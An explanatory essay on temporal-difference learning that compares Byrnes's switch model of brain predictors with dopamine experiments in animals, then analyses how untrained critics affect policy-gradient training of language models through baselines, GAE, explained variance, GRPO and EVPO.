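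Such a predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead (Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example). That is enough for flinching, but digestion goes faster if the body starts producing enzymes well before a meal. To get longer forecasts, Byrnes connects the predictor's output back to its supervisor input through a hardwired switch. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output sets enzyme production and also returns as the supervisor signal. In override mode, hardwired circuitry replaces that output with an innate value, which sets enzyme production and trains the predictor.

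For digestive enzymes, two conditions trigger an override. The circuitry forces production up if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, and forces it down if production has been running for a long time and no food has arrived. At all other times it defers.

Suppose an ancient worm-like animal digs in the seabed for many minutes, so that its surroundings and its behaviour stay constant. While the switch defers, the target equals the output, the error is zero and no connection changes. The predictor is in the same position as the undiscounted critic that rated every state at 7, whose estimates agreed with one another but were arbitrary. Only an override can correct it. If the output starts at 0, each override has the value 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, then each override changes the output by

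$$V \leftarrow V + 0.2\,(1 - V)$$

The output is 0.2 after one override, 0.36 after two, 0.488 after three and about 0.89 after ten. Deferring between overrides changes nothing, so these numbers don't depend on how far apart the overrides are.

Overrides in the same context can also have different values. If 30% of them are 1 and the rest are 0, the output settles around 0.3, where the upward and downward corrections cancel on average. The predictor has then learned the expected value of the next override in that context.

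Byrnes takes a human example from a book by David Burns, who in high school had to overcome a fear of heights to join a stage crew. His drama teacher told him to stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. Burns stood there in terror for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared. In Byrnes's interpretation, the fear predictor kept producing the same output because its context did not change. Eventually a hardwired circuit overrode the alarm and returned Burns's heart rate and stress hormones to normal, which gave the predictor an error to learn from. On this account, the override would not have happened if Burns had climbed down after five minutes. The anecdote illustrates the model well but hardly tests it, because it contains no evidence about what happened in his brain.

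When the context changes, the predictor can learn without an override. Suppose a dog's predictor outputs 0.1 when the dog hears a cupboard open and 0.6 when it sees its bowl a moment later. The later output becomes the target for the earlier one, which, with a learning rate of 0.2, rises to 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2. This update is TD(0) with no reward and no discounting. The later output is a sensible target because it draws on newer information.

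Sometimes the new information is irrelevant, though. For example, someone doing maths homework might be considering taking the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm reminds them of an appointment. Their feelings about the appointment are not evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea. In June 2026, Byrnes added a discussion of such cases, suggesting that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero. He attributes this to a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum, a region beneath the cortex.

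### The next override or the sum of rewards

Byrnes thinks the brain runs many of these loops in parallel, for stress hormones, goosebumps, tears and so on. One loop predicts how good or bad the current thought or plan is overall, so it acts as a critic. In his example, someone feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The sweater's warmth will trigger an override, but only after thirty seconds of walking. Until then the circuitry uses the predictor's favourable output, which keeps the person climbing.

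This critic predicts something different from the textbook one. Write $c_t$ for the context at step $t$ and $R_t$ for the value that an override supplies. The training target for $V(c_t)$ is

$$\text{switch:}\quad \begin{cases} R_t & \text{in override mode} \\ V(c_{t+1}) & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{textbook TD:}\quad r_t + \gamma V(c_{t+1})$$

The textbook target adds the reward to the next estimate, so rewards accumulate. With the switch, an override takes the place of the next estimate, and nothing that happens afterwards enters the target. An override thus has the effect that the end of an episode has in textbook TD. Without discounting, and after enough training, the two versions give these predictions just before the events begin:

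| What is about to happen | Switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A win worth 1 at the end of a game of Go | 1 | 1 |
| A reward of 1, then a reward of 5 a minute later | 1 | 6 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 20 seconds | −1 | −20 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 40 seconds | −1 | −40 |

Byrnes's evidence for the switch comes from everyday experience. He says a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad to him as one that hurts for 20, and that five minutes later he couldn't tell which was which. He connects this with the peak-end rule, a finding in psychology that people judge an episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

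The second row of the table makes the switch look short-sighted. Suppose eating a tasty jelly bean will cause a monster to bite off your arm tomorrow. A predictor of the next override should favour eating it. Byrnes, who gives this example, replies that thinking about tomorrow puts the monster into the present context, so the predictor rates the plan as bad. In his model, long-range planning depends mainly on what the person thinks of, while in textbook TD the value function adds up the later consequences itself.

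Byrnes holds this view tentatively. He expects the brain to be closer to the switch than to the sum, though probably with a weighted average instead of an all-or-nothing choice. He also concedes that either version can imitate the other if rewards can depend on the current value estimate, which would make the two hard to tell apart by experiment.

### How a lasting thought shortens learning

The ten minutes before lunch contain 2,000 steps of 0.3 seconds each. If each moment had its own entry in a table, TD(0) would need about 2,000 lunches to carry the effect of eating to the first step, because the effect would move back one step per lunch, as it did per episode in the corridor of 200 states. Carrying the effect of a vacation back to the moment of planning it a month earlier would take millions of vacations.

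Byrnes answers that part of the context stays the same throughout. The thought "I am getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite. An override at the first bite strengthens the connection from that thought to the enzyme output. The predictor uses the same connection on the bus, so its output there must rise too. If this thought were the only active input, the output at both moments would be 0.2 after one lunch and about 0.89 after ten, as in the seabed example.

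Sharing a connection between moments is a form of function approximation. In the two-state example where the parameter $w$ grew without limit, sharing was harmful because the program never trained on the final step. Here the final event trains the shared connection, so the correction spreads to the other moments that use it.

The shortcut works only if the brain already has the concept of getting lunch and keeps it active. Byrnes attributes both to the cortex, which he thinks builds a model of the world by predicting upcoming sensory input. A grounding signal can then attach to a concept in a few repetitions, but the brain has to learn the concept some other way.

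Rats appear to have both a slow and a fast way of updating value. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes rats searching for rewards in a maze that kept changing. As a rat ran towards a reward port, dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, rose in proportion to the value of each place on the way. When the values changed, some updates spread progressively along the paths the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Others reached places throughout the maze by inference from an internal model. This inference shows that value needn't always move back one step at a time, though it isn't the same as carrying one thought from start to finish.

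### Could the loop oscillate?

A commenter called TLW pointed out that a constant output isn't the only one with zero error in defer-to-predictor mode. If the predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead, its target is its own output 0.3 seconds later. Any wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds therefore matches its target perfectly:

$$V(t) = V(t + 0.3)$$

Overrides might not eliminate the wave either. TLW constructed a case where the circuitry forces the output to 1 for 150 milliseconds, defers for 300, forces it to 0 for 150, defers for 300, then repeats. The best constant output is 0.5, which is wrong during every override, but an output that flips between 1 and 0 every 150 milliseconds is right throughout. TLW also suggested that runaway feedback in such loops would look something like an epileptic seizure.

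Byrnes agreed that the wave has zero error but doubted that it would ever arise. The predictor computes its output from the context and its connection strengths, so the output can't flip several times a second if the context is constant and the connections change slowly. He added that bodily reactions such as a startle can't stop that quickly, and that people don't notice goosebumps coming and going every 150 milliseconds.

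TLW replied that neurons can fire rhythmically even when their input is constant. TLW also doubted that connections could change slowly enough, because people learn from very few events. Byrnes answered that they need only change slowly compared with 0.3 seconds. He said Burns probably stood on the ladder for at least five or ten seconds after becoming calm, and that memory replay could repeat the lesson later. Byrnes also argued that a predictor whose connections change slowly can still respond at once when the context changes, as a flinch requires.

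Byrnes's reply works for a predictor whose output depends only on its context. It is less convincing if the context includes some internal rhythm, because the predictor could then learn to follow that rhythm. Whether real circuits stay stable depends on delays and learning rates that neither of them could specify. Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head, not simulated it. Simulating one loop would be a small project and would at least show which learning rules settle down and which oscillate.

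### Overrides that depend on other predictors

Hardwired circuitry produces an override, but the inputs to that circuitry may be learned. Byrnes gives the example of laughter, which he takes to be innately pleasant. In his account, a hardwired circuit triggers laughter when it receives a certain combination of signals for arousal and calm, and thoughts and memories can set off those signals. Someone lying alone in bed can therefore think of something funny, laugh, and produce a pleasant override without any outside event.

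This makes overrides a weaker source of ground truth. An override doesn't ground a predictor that helps to trigger it, whether directly or through other predictors. Under Byrnes's model, two predictors could in principle each help to trigger the overrides that train the other, and a shared mistake might then persist.

A learned signal can still train a learner well if its content came from outside the learner. Adam Marblestone's essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk describes young songbirds that memorise an older bird's song and then practise thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note moves closer to the memorised song or further from it. The young bird learned this standard from the older bird, so its opinion of its own singing doesn't change the target.

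### The dopamine response moves from the reward to the cue

Most experimental tests of these ideas measure dopamine. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that midbrain dopamine neurons signal the kind of prediction error used in TD learning. The recordings behind the proposal came mostly from monkeys that received juice or pieces of apple.

According to *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, dopamine neurons fire about four to five times a second at rest. An unexpected reward makes them fire faster. Once a cue has reliably preceded the reward, they fire faster after the cue and no longer respond to the reward. If the expected reward doesn't come, their firing drops below the resting rate. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, a review, reports that the response also moves from reward to cue in rodents.

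The TD error has the same pattern. Suppose an unexpected cue predicts a reward of 1, with no discounting. After training, the cue raises the estimated value from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the reward doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The size of the dopamine response to a cue also fits the TD error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the response grows with both the probability and the amount of the reward, and is the same for cues with the same expected value. Cues for a certain drink and for a 50% chance of a drink twice as large should therefore produce equal responses.

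TD(0) also predicts that the dopamine response moves gradually back from the reward to the cue over many trials, passing through the interval between them. For years, experiments failed to find this movement. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, detected it in mice, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in the release of dopamine in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum.

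Amo and colleagues' result is good evidence for step-by-step learning under the conditions they used, but failing to find the shift would not have refuted TD learning in general. With eligibility traces or long returns, an early cue can gain value directly from the first reward. Byrnes thinks the shift can happen but is rare, because a lasting context usually lets an animal skip the intermediate steps. His circuit allows for learning with or without the shift, so the result isn't evidence for or against it.

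Other timing data fit TD less well. Menegas and colleagues trained mice with odours and water. The ventral striatum's dopamine response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, but its response to the odour took weeks of training to develop. The 2017 paper *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* notes that simple TD models don't easily explain this, because a growing expectation should lower the response to the reward and raise the response to the odour at the same time. The mice licked in anticipation of water as the response to the reward fell, so they had evidently learned to expect it before the odour produced much dopamine.

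### A learned cue can teach another cue

If the brain trains on its own predictions, a cue that has gained value should be able to pass some of that value to another cue without further reward. Psychologists have studied this effect, called second-order conditioning, for a century. An experimenter first pairs a tone with food, then pairs a light with the tone without giving any food. Animals begin to respond to the light as well.

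In TD terms, the tone's value is the bootstrapped target for the light. But the tone no longer leads to food, so its own value is falling. Suppose that the tone starts at 1 and the light at 0, the learning rate is 0.2, there is no discounting, and the value after the tone is 0:

| Light–tone pairings without food | Value of the tone | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
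| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The light gains value for four or five pairings and then loses it. Animals' responses generally follow a similar course, with early learning followed by extinction if training continues. The tone can pass on value it got from food earlier, but it can't maintain that value once the food stops.

Byrnes's circuit predicts much the same. When the tone follows the light, the changed context raises the output, and the higher output trains the circuit to respond to the light. When no food arrives, the output falls back, either because the context has changed again or because the hardwired circuitry overrides it. Second-order conditioning therefore supports bootstrapping in general but can't distinguish the switch from the textbook sum.

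Learned cues also compete with each other, as prediction-error learning implies. *How common is a common error term?* describes an experiment in which pigeons first learned that a red key light came before food. The experimenters then paired a click or a diffuse light with the red key, and the birds came to respond to that signal too. Next, a white key light appeared together with the trained signal, followed by the red key. These pigeons were slower to learn to respond to the white key than birds whose extra signal was new. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The trained signal already predicted the red key, so less error was left to drive learning about the white key.

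In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) combined blocking and second-order conditioning to test what the burst of dopamine at a learned cue does. The burst could be an error that teaches the animal about whatever came just before, or it could be the prediction that the brain later compares with the reward.

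The researchers used optogenetics to suppress the burst in genetically modified rats. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes the test of second-order conditioning, in which the rats first learned that a tone predicted food. The researchers then presented a light cue before the tone and inhibited dopamine neurons during the transition between the two. Afterwards the rats responded less to the light cue, as expected if the burst at the tone is the error signal they use to learn about that cue.

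The blocking test checked the other possibility, that the burst carries the prediction of food. Rats that know one cue predicts food normally learn little about a second cue presented with it. If the burst carried the prediction, suppressing it should make the food surprising again, and the rats should learn about the second cue. Maes and colleagues found that the rats still learned little about it. Together, the results are strong evidence that the burst at a learned cue works as a teaching signal, but they don't show what the rats learned from it.

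Two studies of dopamine neurons in rats conflict with the simplest version of TD, TD(0), which has only a value for each state. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to associate the preceding cues with whatever came next, including events of no value to them. They did not treat the cues as good in themselves, as they should have if the activation had added value to the cues. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, Sadacca and colleagues (2016) found that dopamine neurons responded similarly to cues that had come directly before reward and to cues whose link with reward the rats had to infer. These neurons therefore seem to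 receive predictions from a model of the world and to help train that model.

### A rival account that looks backwards

Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that dopamine isn't a TD error. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a light comes on 100 times, and food arrives 10 times, always just after the light. The forward probability, that food follows the light, is 10%, while the backward probability, that the light came before the food, is 100%. An animal that knows how often each event occurs can work out the forward probability from the backward one, so it can learn just from the moments when food arrives and still make predictions.

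In this account, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause. The researchers devised eight tests in which the account and their TD model made different predictions. They report that the results agreed with the account and contradicted the TD model in every test and every animal.

This account needs a grounding signal as much as TD does, because its backward search starts from events that matter in themselves. TD bootstraps by updating an early cue's value from a later estimate, whereas the retrospective learner counts which events came before the reward.

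The results of an experiment on contingency, the degree to which a cue predicts a reward, conflict with Jeong and colleagues' model. Mice first learned that an odour predicted a reward, and then received additional rewards without that odour. When these came without any cue, the mice licked less at the original odour and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue preceded the additional rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. TD learning can explain the difference if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Rewards without a cue raise the value of that state, so the odour brings a smaller increase in value.

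This reply also exposes a weakness of TD as a theory of the brain. Its predictions depend on how a researcher divides an animal's experience into states, so when TD fails a test, a better choice of states may make its predictions fit. The researchers partly addressed this concern by using TD to train neural networks that learned their own representation of the task. The learned representation was close to the best handcrafted one.

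Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, then tested whether dopamine alone could produce the TD pattern. They replaced natural rewards with light that stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In five mice, stimulation followed one odour on 75% of its trials and never followed another. The mice gradually developed a dopamine response to the first odour, a dip when the stimulation did not come, and a weaker response to the stimulation when they could expect it. Three control mice did not develop this pattern. An earlier experiment of this type had not found the pattern, and in this one the odour response and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

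In late 2025, Campbell and colleagues still described the debate as continuing. Dopamine ramps, the slow rises in dopamine that sometimes precede a reward, are another open question. TD theorists interpret them as errors from a value estimate that climbs faster and faster. But in later recordings, ramps appeared only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trials. Any complete theory will have to explain why.

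### Evidence for the circuit itself

The findings on cues and rewards fit many kinds of TD learning. Byrnes also proposes where the parts of his circuit are and how they connect. He places most short-term predictors in the striatum and nearby areas, and the switches in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his proposal, dopamine neurons carry the supervisor signal (or something closely related, such as the error) back to the predictors.

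Campbell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on that wiring. In their trained mice, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens responded more and more to the odour that predicted stimulation, as a value estimate should. The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice in seven different patterns. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell below its resting level when it stopped. A simple formula, which adds recent D1 activity and subtracts slightly earlier activity, accounted for 81% of the variance in dopamine recordings not used to fit it. Since these mice had learned nothing about the stimulation, the subtraction central to TD learning appears to be innate.

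They also silenced the nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water grew sharply, but the response to unpredicted water did not change. So this region supplies at least part of the prediction that normally cancels the dopamine response to an expected reward.

These results fit Byrnes's general arrangement, in which a learned guess travels from the striatum through hardwired connections and returns as a teaching signal. But Campbell and colleagues describe the loop between dopamine neurons and the striatum as a longstanding idea, so their results also support older theories that include this loop. They didn't test the distinctive part of Byrnes's proposal, that an innate signal replaces the guess.

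One of their findings doesn't match the simplest form of his circuit. While D1 stimulation stayed constant, dopamine remained below its resting level, and the stronger the stimulation, the lower it fell. Textbook TD with discounting predicts this, because its error in continuous time is

$$\dot{V}(t) + \ln(\gamma)\,V(t)$$

where $\dot{V}$ is the rate at which the value estimate is changing. When the estimate is constant, $\dot{V}$ is zero, and the remaining term is negative if $\gamma$ is below 1. Byrnes's toy circuit has no error at all in this situation. He leaves out discounting for simplicity and accepts that the brain may use it, so the finding doesn't refute him. With discounting, however, the worm's output of 0.89 would slowly fall while the switch deferred, and the time between overrides would matter after all.

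The discount rate also limits how far ahead a loop can predict. Campbell and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.53 per second, close to an earlier estimate of 0.56, although another group had found about 0.9. At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 0.2% of its full value. If this rate applied throughout the brain, no such loop could prepare the body for a lunch ten minutes away, even if the context stayed constant. Byrnes's longer forecasts therefore need loops that discount far more slowly.

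Marblestone judges the theory "far from validated in its details" but finds support for its broader claims. A 2023 study he cites found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Brain areas that hold many specific innate rules would plausibly need such variety. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This resembles Byrnes's set of separate predictors, each with its own supervisor. Neither finding shows how a supervisor signal combines with a predictor's guess.

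The best available evidence favours a predictor of the discounted sum of future rewards over a predictor of the next outcome alone. Schultz's review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes monkeys doing a task with several steps, in which a reward became more likely towards the end. The discounted sum was highest in the middle of the sequence. A predictor of the next outcome, counting a missed reward as an override of 0, would give its highest estimate near the end. The monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the errors calculated from the sum.

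Nobody designed that task to test Byrnes's switch, and a weighted average of the two versions might fit the data equally well. A cleaner experiment would use two cues, one followed by a small reward and the other by the same small reward and then, reliably, a large one. If Byrnes is right about the switch, and nothing else in the animal's context represents the later reward, the two cues should eventually produce equal dopamine responses.

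## What an untrained critic does to the policy it guides

When a program trains a policy and a critic together, the policy starts learning from the critic before the critic has learned anything. The harm depends mainly on how the program uses the critic's estimates. If it only subtracts them from observed returns, an untrained critic makes learning noisier but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction on average. If the estimates also stand in for future rewards, the critic's errors can steer the policy towards worse actions.

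### A baseline cannot bias the gradient

The policy here is a network with parameters $\theta$ that gives each action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Policy gradient methods change $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$G_t$ is the return from step $t$ on. The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction that makes $a_t$ more likely in $s_t$. The bracketed term sets the size and sign of the update. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually the critic's estimate $V(s_t)$, so the policy learns to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested PPO on classic control problems with several baselines and with none. Removing the baseline made learning much more variable, especially on long tasks.

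*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves in one line that the baseline adds nothing to the average. Fix a state and average the baseline's term over the actions that the policy might take:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so the probabilities cancel in the first step. The second step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Both steps hold for any value of $b(s)$, whether it comes from a perfect critic or a random one.

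Suppose a single choice between moves A and B decides a game. A wins (reward 1), B loses (reward 0), and the policy picks each half the time. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it makes A more likely. The score, which is the derivative of the chosen move's log-probability with respect to that parameter, is +0.5 after A and −0.5 after B.

| Baseline | Gradient sample after A | Gradient sample after B | Average |
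|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |

The average is always 0.25, but with a baseline of 10 the program needs about 360 games before the typical error of its estimate falls to 0.25.

Noise can still do lasting damage, because the proof concerns the average at the current policy and a program updates its policy after every batch. With a baseline of −10 and one game per update, any move the program tries becomes more likely. If it tries B first, it will then try A less often and may take a long time to learn that A wins.

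The proof also requires that the baseline not depend on the action or on anything that follows it. A critic that has already trained on the current batch can violate this condition. If it has memorised every return, $G_t - V(s_t)$ is zero everywhere and the policy learns nothing. Programs therefore compute the advantages before updating the critic.

### How the critic's errors get into the gradient

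The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state. Full returns give only a noisy estimate of it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduced this noise by letting the critic supply part of the return. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up TD errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

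Collecting the terms by what they contain shows where the critic comes in:

$$\hat{A}_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda) \sum_{l \ge 1} (\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}\, V(s_{t+l})$$

The first term is an ordinary baseline and causes no bias. If $\lambda = 1$, the last sum disappears and leaves the observed return minus the baseline, which is unbiased however bad the critic is. If $\lambda < 1$, the advantage also includes the critic's estimate of the next state's value. The next state depends on the action (in a language model, it is the text so far plus the chosen token), so the proof that a baseline causes no bias doesn't apply to this estimate. The advantage is then unbiased only if the critic is right about the later states.

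In long answers, the critic's estimates can make up nearly all of the estimated return. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a final reward 100 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% goes to the critic's estimates of the states in between.

Suppose the result in the game of A and B arrives 100 steps after the choice, and an untrained critic happens to rate every position after A at 0.2 and every position after B at 0.7. The average gradient is then about −0.12 instead of the correct 0.25. Playing more games makes the program follow this gradient more exactly, so it chooses B, the losing move, more reliably. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because even unlimited data may leave the policy at a poor solution.

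Not every error has this effect. If the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere and all games have the same length, the errors cancel between A and B. When answers differ in length, even a constant error can mislead the policy. Suppose a language model fails every problem and its critic outputs 0.5 for every state. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token that ends the answer gets an advantage of −0.5, and a token with 100 more to follow gets −0.003. The policy learns to keep writing, even though neither stopping nor continuing earns any reward.

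A partly trained critic can still be good enough to guide a policy. Schulman and colleagues trained critics alongside the policies of simulated robots, and a two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. With $\lambda = 0$, the bias was excessive and performance was poor.

Critic errors can do more harm when training language models. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a nearly perfect score. They used a variant of PPO that limits how far the probability of each token can move. Training was stable with $\lambda = 1$ but unstable with $\lambda = 0.99$. The critic was predicting values outside the range 0 to 1, although every return was 0 or 1. When they confined its predictions to that range, training with $\lambda = 0.99$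 became stable too, which suggests that the critic's errors had caused the instability.

With a fixed $\lambda$, a program also relies more on its critic as answers get longer. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the final reward's weight at the first token is 0.37 for a 100-token answer but only 0.00004 for a 1,000-token answer. Some programs therefore set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which keeps that weight at about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer, or 0.14 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

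### Explained variance

With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, and engineers commonly judge it by its explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(G - V(s)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

Suppose every attempt at a task returns 1 or 0. From half of the states the policy succeeds with probability 0.2, and from the other half with probability 0.8. The state values have a variance of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Randomness in the outcome from each state adds $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so the returns have a variance of 0.25.

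An untrained critic might output 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, regardless of the state, which gives its outputs a variance of 0.16. The true values have a variance of 0.09 and are unrelated to these outputs, so the critic's errors have a variance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Luck adds another 0.16, giving the advantages a variance of 0.41. The returns have a variance of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the explained variance is $1 - 0.41/0.25 = -0.64$.

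| Critic's output in the two kinds of state | Variance of its errors | Variance of the advantages | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9, at random | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 in both (a constant) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (perfect) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A perfect critic reaches only 0.36 here because it can't predict luck. The two critics in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained language models to use tools, ended at 0.76 and 0.79 after a warm-up and further training. Those figures depend on both the predictability of the tasks and the quality of the critics.

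If a critic's output is unrelated to the returns, its explained variance is minus the ratio of the output's variance to the returns' variance, which is zero if the output is constant and negative otherwise. Starting a new critic as a sensible constant can therefore make it harmless as a baseline. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) did this for the control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* by setting the weights of the critic's last layer to zero.

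Explained variance, however, ignores constant errors, so a critic that outputs 10.2 and 10.8 in the example scores 0.36, the same as a perfect one. Using that critic as a baseline would make the gradient estimate nearly as noisy as using the constant 10 in the game of A and B. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) proves that the variance of such an estimate grows without limit as the baseline moves away from the best one. Many PPO programs avoid this problem by subtracting the batch average from the advantages.

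Even a correct value can be a poor baseline. *ABC* (2026) analyses the same game, which has one winning and one losing move. If the policy already picks the winner 90% of the time, the true value is 0.9. Subtracting it gives a gradient variance of 0.058, compared with 0.0009 without a baseline. The variance is higher because the rare losing move has a large score, and the baseline changes the advantage that multiplies it from 0 to −0.9. Explained variance is zero in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference.

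The result also depends on what the critic has to predict. When Qi and colleagues measured explained variance against bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable, because the targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, which were easy to match. Explained variance became believable when they measured it against observed outcomes instead.

### The group average in GRPO

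In GRPO, the average reward of a group of $K$ answers to the same prompt serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage $(R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$, where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If all the answers earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $\sigma_R$ because that division gives some prompts more weight than others.

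Strictly speaking, the average breaks the rule for baselines because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. But *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that $R_i - \bar{R}$ equals $(K-1)/K$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the average reward of the other answers. With $K = 16$ answers, this shrinks the gradient by about 6% without changing its direction.

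The group-average baseline has no cold start because it is computed from observed rewards from the first batch on. But it needs several answers per prompt and doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. If the two kinds of state in the example were stages of the same answer, the group average would be the constant baseline in the table.

### EVPO: switching baselines at zero

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, propose using the critic only when its explained variance is positive. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true state values and $R$ the variance due to luck. Then

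$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

The researchers treat the critic and the batch average as two noisy measurements of a state's value. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining such measurements, would give the batch average a weight of $K = P_A/(P_A + P_B)$. Their theorem is that

$$\mathrm{EV} \le 0 \iff P_A \ge P_B \iff K \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody can calculate $K$ during training because it depends on the unknown true values, but the sign of the explained variance shows which measurement should get more weight. For each prompt, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline if the sign is positive and the average return otherwise. The variance of the advantages is then $R + \min(P_A, P_B)$, the lower of the variances the two baselines would give.

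The theorem assumes a single reward at the end, $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, and critic errors that are independent of luck. The independence is plausible if the critic hasn't trained on the attempts it is judging. The theorem also uses exact variances, whereas the program estimates them from a limited number of attempts, and the researchers don't bound the estimation error. It covers the variance of the advantages, which can differ greatly from that of the gradient, so it doesn't guarantee a better policy. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing choice by blending the critic with the average of the other answers, using a weight fitted to observed returns.

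Pan and colleagues first trained a policy with ordinary PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of 500 training steps. During those steps, the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. This alone doesn't show that the critic caused these problems, since an untrained policy also fails often.

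They then added random noise to a fully trained critic's outputs during 150 further steps on FrozenLake, where a player crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The critic's values averaged about 0.5 in size, and the noise had standard deviations of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Success fell with each increase and collapsed completely at 10. Such noise adds no bias when $\lambda = 1$, so variance alone can ruin a policy. But the decline was gradual, even though a standard deviation of 1 already puts explained variance far below zero, since the variance of a win-or-lose return is at most 0.25. Below zero, a constant is a better baseline than the critic, but the policy doesn't necessarily collapse.

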